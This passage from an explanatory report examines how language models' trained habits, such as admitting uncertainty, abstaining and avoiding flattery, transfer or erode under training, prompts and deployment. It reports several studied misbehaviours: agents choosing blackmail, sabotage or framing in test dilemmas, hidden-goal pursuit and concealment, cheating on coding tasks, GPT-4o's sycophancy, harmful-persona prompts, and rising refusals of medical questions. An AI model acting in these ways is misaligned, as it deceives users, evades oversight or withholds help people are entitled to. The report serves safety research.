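| Downside-aware planning | Noticing hazards early and preferring reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protecting the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Preferring open criteria to prestige | 0.515 | 0.752 |
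| Universalizable fairness | Using standards that hold if the parties change places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

Truthfulness and metacognitive transparency are the traits closest to epistemic discipline, and they gained the fewest points. OpenAI's blog post on the study also mentions "epistemic humility", which overlaps with both but is not one of the paper's 15 traits. The other eight traits include "dense usefulness", which means fitting practical help into a short reply, so the training didn't simply reward longer answers with more caveats.

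In one example, which resembles the nurse's request for a one-word answer without caveats, a user with itchy eyes every spring asks to be told "definitively" what the cause is. The baseline replies that it is classic hay fever. The trained model still hedges and gives a useful answer, replying that hay fever is by far the most likely explanation but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online.

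The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics including deception, cheating on programming tasks and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were significant. The gains included one on MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues designed to separate lies from mistakes.

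The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real user conversations, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11 points on the other 37 evaluations, so artificial tests may overstate the improvement users would notice.

### Transfer from health to other subjects

In a stricter test, the researchers replaced 5% of the standard mix with only health conversations, again rewarding beneficial behaviour. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test of whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to deceive the user, its score rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Another model, trained on every subject except health and science, improved on health evaluations.

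The trait model also scored higher than the baseline on a software benchmark, 30.5% against 23.4%, even though it had received less of the standard training. The study's error margins cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so one run could have turned out better by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because separate runs with different trait conversations also showed gains.

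Part of the improvement came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. On medical questions, refusals rose from 0.7% to 8.5%. The paper does not show how many of those questions the model could have answered correctly, so readers cannot count false abstentions.

To check the effect of refusals, the researchers compared only the cases where both models answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. Seven of the 20 test the traits it was trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061. On three tests of deception and scheming, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.011, so the trained model was hardly more honest there when it answered. On medical questions, it still had a gain of 0.078.

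### Harmful personas and harmful retraining

The researchers also placed instructions to adopt a persona before the conversations in five health evaluations. The harmful medical persona encouraged bad advice, including overconfident claims where the facts were uncertain, which directly undermines epistemic discipline. The last column of this table shows the effect of the trait training, measured as the trained model's lead over the baseline.

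| Instruction before the conversation | Baseline | Trained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Persona that invites forbidden mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |

Both models scored worse under the harmful personas, but the trained model's scores fell much less. The effect of the training more than tripled with the personas, so a test without them would greatly understate its value. The scores measure the quality and safety of health advice in general. The trained model may have resisted the personas partly by refusing to answer, but the analysis of refusals did not include the persona tests.

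*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* did not test a model that was only prompted to show the traits. The closest condition was the helpful persona, a prompt asking for careful guidance that takes uncertainty into account. With nothing opposing it, this prompt raised the baseline's score on the five evaluations to 0.483, slightly above the trained model's score without a prompt. Combining the prompt with training gave 0.548, close to the baseline plus their separate gains. This differs from the experiments in which restoring a prompt made a trained model worse.

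No baseline puts a harmful persona after a helpful system prompt, so the results don't show how much of the prompt's gain would last under the pressure that the trained model withstood.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trait model and the comparison model to give bad medical advice. On two health tests, the trait model's scores fell by an average of 0.26 and the comparison model's by about 0.33. On three wider alignment tests, the average falls were 0.10 and about 0.36. Retraining thus harmed the trait model's medical advice nearly as much as the comparison model's, but affected its other behaviour less.

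This comparison can't show that the traits were responsible. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, whereas the trait model had received both the standard mix and the trait conversations. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's behaviour. Running the same harmful fine-tuning on the baseline from the other experiments would show whether the traits made the difference.

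### When training fixes only the test

Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas show that training can improve a model's results on a test without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it took the unethical option in scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

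| Training data | Size (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better explanations of the action | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of good actions in nearly identical situations had little effect. Responses that explained the ethical reasons worked much better. Conversations in which the AI gives advice worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, although the AI in them has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. The model shown these conversations also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour.

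Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test score without improving the wider audit to match. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data. The test is then no longer a good measure of the behaviour it was meant to represent. The result could be just as misleading if a company trained the drug assistant on questions with a missing dose and then tested it on more of them.

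Kutasov and colleagues are cautious even about their better methods. Claude Opus 4.5 never took the unethical option in these dilemmas, but they write that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. The same caution applies to OpenAI's results, because a model can improve on most of 53 tests and still behave badly in situations the tests don't cover.

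### Training a model to admit mistakes

Honesty training can transfer widely and still damage the model. Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the assistant first gives a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

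The test was very different. A system prompt gave the model a goal, such as obtaining a user's email address during a lesson, and told it to keep the goal secret. The researchers questioned the model after tasks of 20 to 150 turns. F1 (the score from the persona tests) for detecting hidden goals from the model's admissions was 0 with the original model and 0.98 with the trained one. The trained habit thus overrode a direct instruction in the system prompt, which most instruction-hierarchy training is meant to prevent. The same training might lead the drug assistant to reveal information that a hospital has good reason to keep confidential.

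The model still revealed more when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question than with an open one. It also remained just as likely to pursue the hidden goal, so the habit of admitting faults when asked transferred without the separate habit of avoiding them.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li later measured how much the training reduced accuracy. They repeated it on two versions of GPT-4.1, training one on wrong answers that the model never gives on its own and the other on mistakes that it does make. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the first version was wrong 48% of the time and the second 11%. A model trained by the original method was wrong 43% of the time. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and about zero in another, but the original method greatly reduced accuracy compared with either figure.

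However, the version that stayed accurate was much worse at admitting hidden goals. Chaurasia and colleagues also tested the models under pressure closer to the training. They inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, and later asked the model whether that answer was true. The score was the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. When a system prompt told the model to defend its answer, both trained versions continued to score well, but the untrained model did not. When the prompt also told it to conceal any mistake, the version trained on foreign mistakes scored 48 points, while the other scored 5, no better than the untrained model.

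The cause remains unknown. Training on mistakes that the model rarely made gave almost the same transfer as training on its most common ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the model treats its own mistakes as true and so never learns to admit errors it can recognize. A failure to learn to reject its own answers doesn't explain the result either, since the accurate version rejected its own wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the other version. These results come from one model and mostly one training run per version.

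Neither version is satisfactory for an assistant that people rely on. A model that readily admits its errors but makes several times as many has poor epistemic discipline, no matter how widely the habit of admitting them transfers.

### Prompts used during training

The prompt a model sees during training affects what it learns. Suppose a company fine-tunes the drug assistant on answers with probabilities and leaves the instruction to give them in every example. The usual fine-tuning loss for a token is:

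loss = −log(probability the model gave to that token)

With the instruction, the model might already give the right token a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Without it, the probability might be only 5%, for a loss of 3.0. Training with the instruction therefore changes the weights little, and the model may continue to depend on the instruction. Removing the instruction from the training examples changes the weights more, so that the model learns to produce the right token without it. Li and Gu's context distillation uses the same principle.

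To improve their dilemma data, Kutasov and colleagues added a system prompt about uncertainty, honesty and respect for rules while Claude wrote the responses, then removed the prompt before training. The responses contained better explanations, and training on them lowered the rate of unethical choices to about 3%.

They also tried training the model on well-behaved responses to a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour more, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the prompt. For the drug assistant, the company could include training examples in which the system prompt or a nurse asks for no caveats but the answer keeps an important one. It would also need examples where dropping a caveat is right, or the model might learn to ignore all requests for brevity.

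The reverse technique is called inoculation prompting. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes work by Wichers and colleagues, who told models to misbehave while training them on bad examples. The models then misbehaved less once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the bad behaviour, training put less pressure on the weights to change. The same mechanism could limit the transfer of a good habit if every training example includes an instruction to follow it.

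### Features of training that go with broad transfer

The reward matters more than the subject of the conversations, so training on difficult conversations about uncertainty is not enough if the reward ignores how the model handles that uncertainty. In a control experiment, OpenAI's researchers used the same trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. The resulting model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

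The quality of the example responses also matters when a model learns by imitation. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote a draft and then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why) in view. Without the rewriting, the trained model chose the unethical option 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The conversations were equally far from the test in both cases, so that distance cannot explain the lower rate.

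Varied training helps, but it doesn't have to cover many subjects. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to their ordinary chat training, behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, even though the tools were of no use in the conversations. OpenAI's training on health conversations alone transferred to programming. Those conversations varied in the kind of judgement they required, which may matter more than the range of subjects.

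The amount of training data is a poor guide to how lasting its effect will be. Li, Phuong and Tan needed only 770 examples, but in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), 230,000 documents had little lasting effect. The researchers trained one model on stories and articles about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning. On questions resembling the documents, the first model did best and the second worst, though the gap was small. On most chat tests, the first two models scored about the same, and on tests with software agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

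Anthropic had more success when it trained a model on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The later training may explain the conflict. Anthropic followed the documents with training that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's described the character the model itself was supposed to have. No experiment separates these explanations. If later training is the main one, developers would need to keep rewarding a model for stating uncertainty while they train it for other skills. This would also fit the results for Tülu 3, which abstained less after training that rewarded only correct output.

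## Prompted reasoning steps and trained reasoning

Language models first wrote out their reasoning before answering because users prompted them to. Developers now train models to do this, often after the models have learned to admit what they don't know. OpenAI tested whether good habits survive training that opposes them by retraining on bad medical advice. Reasoning training usually doesn't address abstention, but it can still make models worse at abstaining.

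### From a request to a default

In 2022, Wei and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, in which they put a few worked examples before each question and the models then wrote out their reasoning steps. That same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount this history and measure how much the two prompts still help.

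A model writes its reply in order, so reasoning steps can help only if they come before the answer. When asked how much water was in a mixture of two drinks, Llama 3.1 8B began with "16 liters", calculated the correct figure of 15, then continued reasoning until it returned to 16. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, wrote its steps first and got 15. Neither model was prompted to write steps.

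These are the scores of three models on school mathematics problems:

| Model | Question only (%) | With "Let's think step by step" (%) | With worked examples, best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama, but only about two for the models with more training in mathematics. The worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts such a model from the problem. A prompt that once produced step-by-step reasoning can therefore hurt a model trained to reason that way, much as restoring a prompt sometimes hurts models after context distillation.

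### What the phrase still adds

To measure what the phrase adds, researchers need to know how well a model does without reasoning, but many models reason even without the phrase. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. The team compared two kinds of direct answer in 36 models. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they also wrote the opening of the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

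The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, asking it to think step by step added 2.7 points to its requested answers and 16.0 to its forced ones. The difference arose because 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens. If long answers already have the full benefit of reasoning and short ones have none, then:

gain over requested answers ≈ gain over forced answers × (1 − share of long answers)

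That gives 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Written reasoning still helps this model a lot, but the prompt adds little because the model usually writes out its reasoning without being prompted. On a set of logic and language tasks, where only 39% of its requested answers were long, the prompt added 8.0 points.

The prompt would presumably add even less with the reasoning mode on. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

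Models also sometimes keep up the trained habit when told to stop. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any working "under any circumstances", and on school mathematics the models still gave long answers a third of the time. Some long answers only restated the question, but in a sample taken under a milder instruction, 63% of those on this question set contained real reasoning. Showing the models five questions with bare answers cut the share of long answers to 4.0%, from 43.7% under the milder instruction alone. A hospital could therefore suppress the drug assistant's reasoning unintentionally by putting short sample answers in its system prompt.

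### Instructions about how to reason

Even if asking a model to reason adds little, a developer may still want to shape the reasoning, for instance by having the model list its assumptions or consider counterarguments. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested simpler rules that software can check: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write in capitals or avoid commas. They gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one rule. In one condition, the rule applied to the reasoning a model writes before its reply. In the other, it applied to reasoning the model wrote out in the reply itself.

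The models followed the rule 57.3% of the time in the reply and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. Qwen3-235B, which did best in its replies, followed it 78.7% of the time there and 25.0% of the time in the reasoning. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to. The 15.6% figure probably overstates how much control the instructions gave, because 14 of the 52 language rules required English, which many models would have reasoned in anyway.

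Compliance was lowest on the question sets that were hardest for the models. When Kwon and colleagues told a model that it had broken the rule and let it try again, compliance rose by about 17 points on average, but no model reached 45%. They also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning edited to follow such rules. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and to 44% with more training, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73% and then 68%.

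A company that wants the drug assistant to check premises should therefore ask for the check in the reply, where the model is more likely to carry it out and a nurse can read it. The model could still list assumptions that had no influence on its reasoning. Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about the reply itself. *When Thinking Fails*, a 2025 study of 15 models, found that explicit reasoning can reduce instruction-following, and that models paid less attention to the constraints when they reasoned first.

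Format rules barely cover premises, but two studies of abstention used prompts with instructions about the substance of the reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five reasoning models to use only the information given, add no assumptions and reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On unanswerable competition problems, the models abstained between 17% and 54% of the time. In the other cases, they invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the models that were repeating themselves and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

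The second prompt, from Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues' *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), was an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as the model noticed that information was missing. The models typically mentioned the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. An instruction to reason in detail did lengthen the reasoning, by about 290 tokens on unanswerable questions in the smaller models. Models seem to follow an instruction better here when it agrees with their training than when it opposes it.

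As in Li and Gu's abstention study, the models often identified the gap in their reasoning but didn't act on it in their replies. They showed the opposite pattern with format rules, which they followed more often in the reply than in the reasoning. Compliance in either the reasoning or the reply is therefore a poor predictor of compliance in the other.

### Abstention after reasoning training

Reasoning is now a very durable behavior in language models, but it doesn't make them disciplined about evidence. The main evidence is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in June 2025. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. A model should abstain when the answer is unknown or may have changed, when the question rests on a false premise or is a matter of opinion, or when the context or the user's intent is unclear. For three of the mathematics and science datasets,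 the researchers deleted everything before the final question in each problem and kept the complete problems for comparison. Another language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether each reply was an abstention.

The table shows average results for 12 of the 20 models. The Tülu 3 versions were trained in succession from the same Llama base model, and each of the last two reasoning models appears below the model it was trained from.

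| Model | Answerable correct (%) | Abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 42 | 44 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after training on examples | 65 | 43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 74 | 53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after rewards for verifiable answers | 75 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50 | 49 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after training on examples | 70 | 57 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after training on preferences | 79 | 67 |
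| Tülu 3 70B, after rewards for verifiable answers | 79 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80 | 43 |

In the two reasoning models, accuracy rose by three and five points while abstention fell by 20 and 28. These drops are much stronger evidence of erosion than the results for Tülu 3, whose last training stage lowered abstention by only one or two points on average. The Tülu averages also hide differences between kinds of question. Training on examples sharply reduced the 8B model's abstention when the context lacked a necessary fact, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Part of Tülu's improvement on other questions may come from training on examples that resemble one of the test sets.

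Some of the fall in the reasoning models' abstention may come from the test procedure. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and started s1.1's reply with the words "Final Answer:", which could discourage a model from saying that there isn't one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained 66% of the time, as often as Llama 3.3 70B, so reasoning models don't all abstain less than ordinary ones. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare o1 with a version without the reasoning training.

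Here too, models identified missing information and answered anyway. One question was how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but it omitted the ladder's length and speed. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it, then tried several lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice options. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy improved, but it abstained just as often on one mathematics set and less often on another.

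### Rewards that favour guessing

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward for correct answers. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this more directly by training four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" received 0. Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher average reward than abstaining.

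They then replaced a tenth of the problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for which only "I don't know" earned 1. Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at u, and the chance that its best answer is right, if there is one, at p. The average rewards are:

abstain: u

answer: (1 − u) × p

If u is 60%, abstaining is always better, because answering can earn at most 0.4 on average. But if the problem is almost certainly answerable (u = 1%) and the model has only a 5% chance of solving it, answering still earns nearly five times as much as abstaining. The reward therefore trains a model to notice defective questions, but not to abstain when a sound question is too hard for it.

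The results on a separate set of unanswerable mathematics problems, and on answerable school problems, were:

| Model | Abstention, ordinary training (%) | Abstention, with 10% unanswerable (%) | School problems, ordinary training (%) | School problems, with 10% unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
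| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

A tenth was enough for the three larger models, while the smallest needed about 30%. The habit also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained 99% of the time, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so it didn't test whether the model had also started declining factual questions it could have answered.

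### The same prompt after later training

The study by Song and colleagues also shows that later training can weaken a prompted habit. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct followed this instruction on 30% of the unanswerable mathematics problems in the table before reinforcement learning, and on 8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training changed the model's weights, but the wording of the instruction stayed the same.

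A more detailed prompt can restore some of the abstention that training removed. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear or rests on a wrong assumption. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were unwarranted. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, since it doesn't teach a model to reason about uncertainty.

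The comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, published in September 2026, supports that doubt. They tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families, along with instruction-tuned versions of the same models that had no reasoning training. Even when prompted to abstain if information was missing, the reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions did better on the unanswerable questions overall, though only in four of the six pairs. A company that upgrades the drug assistant to a reasoning model should therefore retest its old prompt about missing doses, because the upgrade could make the prompt less effective.

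Repeating the instruction partway through the reasoning may help. Liu and colleagues ran a probe while the model reasoned. When the probe predicted that the question was unanswerable, the software stopped the model and inserted an instruction to avoid unstated assumptions and abstain. Abstention on the competition problems rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The original prompt already contained much the same instruction, so the gain must come from the timing, the interruption or the more forceful wording.

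### Training models to abstain again

Tsvilodub and colleagues also retrained four reasoning models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on a mix in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Their reward is meant to make a model stop once it has found a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If the model never mentions any, the last term is zero. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and then abstains earns 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it continues to 40. If it continues to 40 and then guesses, it earns 0.13. A model that guesses without ever mentioning missing information earns 0.50, so the reward could in principle train a model not to mention it. In practice,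 the smaller models still mentioned it at about the same point as before.

The retraining raised abstention by 15 or 18 points on average (the paper gives both figures), shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by three points. A simpler reward, given only for correct answers and justified abstentions, lowered accuracy by two points. On most types of unanswerable question in AbstentionBench, it raised the smaller models' abstention from 69% to 85%, compared with 77% for the more elaborate reward. Together with the results of Song and colleagues, this suggests that rewarding abstention at all is the important step, and that penalising surplus reasoning mainly saves computing time.

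The retrained models still had the prompt about missing information during testing, so these gains came on top of prompting. Retraining also led the models to decline some answerable questions, 18.4% of them in a separate check on Qwen3 4B. The probe method from Liu and colleagues did worse on the same questions, declining 33.3% of the answerable ones without raising abstention on the unanswerable ones. This may be because the original model, with its prompt, already handled 79% of the unanswerable questions correctly.

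## Observations of deployed assistants

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the questions and scripted the objections, and in many of the long conversations, other models played the users. A deployed assistant talks with people who come back for months with problems nobody planned for. Among millions of users, even a rare failure happens often enough for the assistant's developer to notice.

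But developers rarely change one thing at a time. When users complained in spring 2026 that Claude's responses had got worse, Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes in its products. One lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. The API, through which other companies use the models, was unaffected. A user who saw Claude Code check fewer premises at the time might have blamed the model's training, when the product had lowered how much the model reasoned by default.

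### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

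OpenAI changed the prompt first, describing this as a way to reduce much of the harm quickly. It doesn't say the change failed, and it started rolling back the model too soon afterwards to give the new prompt a proper trial. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy from before or after either step. It also didn't say whether it kept the new prompt after restoring the old model, so both steps may have contributed to any improvement after Monday.

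The episode is better evidence about how a trained habit gets lost. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the fall in abstention after training that rewarded only correct answers, except that here the competing reward came from users' approval.

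OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up on a flattering reply doesn't capture the regret a user may later feel about relying on many such replies.

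A rollback restores a model's earlier behavior by restoring its old weights, without prompting or new training, but it also discards anything else the update improved. A prompt can leave those improvements in place, and OpenAI could deploy one within hours. OpenAI's plans for a lasting fix included changes to both training and system prompts.

xAI, the developer of Grok, relied on prompts alone for a similar problem that July. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis. It also told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later extended that instruction with the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version had left a gap. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, records these changes, but xAI gave no figures for their effect.

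Days earlier, a prompt change had apparently led Grok 3 to post antisemitic remarks. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt could be the whole explanation, since small prompt changes don't affect other models that much. If Bicking is right, the change exposed a weakness in Grok's trained habits.

### Instructions in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic was the only major developer publishing the system prompts of its chat products in April 2026, according to Willison. Its archive has pages in several languages, but the prompts are in English.

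The most explicit rules against sycophancy are in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), the Spanish edition of that model's page. The prompt tells Claude never to open a reply by praising the question, to point out flaws in dubious claims, and to think through a user's correction before accepting it, because users make mistakes too. It also tells Claude to check for false presuppositions when uncertain.

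In Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, released that autumn, omit these rules. Both prompts instead warn that Claude may forget its instructions in long conversations and that Anthropic may append a reminder to the user's message. The pages don't print the reminder, but a user posted unverified text of it that includes the rule against praise, so Anthropic may have moved that rule rather than dropped it.

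Anthropic has since reworded its description of the reminder in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026):

| Date of prompt | Model | Description of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | None |
| Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Claude "may forget its instructions" |
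| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Claude "may forget its instructions" |
| January 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Exists "to help Claude remember its instructions" |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | "Helps Claude keep its instructions" |
| November 2026 | Opus 5 | "Helps Claude keep its instructions" |

The biggest change in wording, from forgetting to remembering, came between two prompts for Opus 4.5 that give the same model identifier. The weights had presumably not changed, so the new wording can't reflect an improvement in memory from training.

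The reminder mainly shows that Anthropic expects instruction drift in its own product. Reminders reduced such drift in experiments, but they can overcorrect. Fitzgerald complains in *The Long Conversation Problem* that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic. This is one user's opinion, but a model that starts finding fault because a conversation is long is no better disciplined than one that starts agreeing for the same reason.

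Later prompts deal more with uncertainty. Under the Fable 5 prompt, if Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true, it should say so and suggest a web search. The Opus 5 prompt has the same rule but also calls for brief disclaimers and caveats. By 30 October 2026, it had gained a rule about non-prescription medicines for children. If Claude can't find the product's label, it should refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor rather than give a dose from memory.

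That rule prompts the model to abstain in almost the same field as the drug assistant's, but it wouldn't help the nurses because it exempts healthcare professionals asking for work. Anthropic also states that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so a hospital that builds its assistant there gets the trained habits but has to write prompts for the rest itself.

### What a repeated instruction indicates

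Developers often state the same rule several times in one prompt. Breunig (2026), in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, argues that they have to when the behaviour they want conflicts with the model's training. Instructions for ChatGPT's image tool told the model eight times not to reply after it returned a picture. Breunig attributes the repetition to OpenAI's training, which had taught the model to keep the conversation going. A leaked prompt for Fable 5 includes the same copyright rule six times.

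Repetition can have other causes. The six copies are in differently named sections, and Claude's full prompt seems to be assembled from blocks for individual features, so different teams may have included the rule independently. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that a long new section on lyrics appeared in the Fable 5.1 prompt within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic.

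The Fable 5.1 system prompt includes an instruction that Claude avoid the word "honestly". In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls this a hot fix and suggests that either the habit was hard to train out or somebody reported it too late. Only the first explanation would mean that training had failed, so the instruction alone doesn't show that it did.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic confirms one case in which a prompt made up for a shortfall in the model. It says that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with some child-safety problems, which it planned to address through training in future models. The problems weren't epistemic, but the case shows that a developer may first adjust the prompt and then address the problem in training.

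The subject of a rule can be better evidence of a model's behavior than the number of times the rule appears. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex forbid talk of goblins, gremlins and raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. Such a specific rule suggests that the model had brought them up before. An instruction to admit uncertainty is weaker evidence of a problem, because a developer might give it to any model, including one that already admits uncertainty reliably.

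A developer with many users also has reason to add such a line when training has mostly worked. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o rollback. If each user asked one question a week that invited flattery, and the trained model avoided flattery 99.9% of the time, it would still flatter users 500,000 times a week. A sentence that halved that number would be worth including, though an outsider might take it as a sign that the training had failed.

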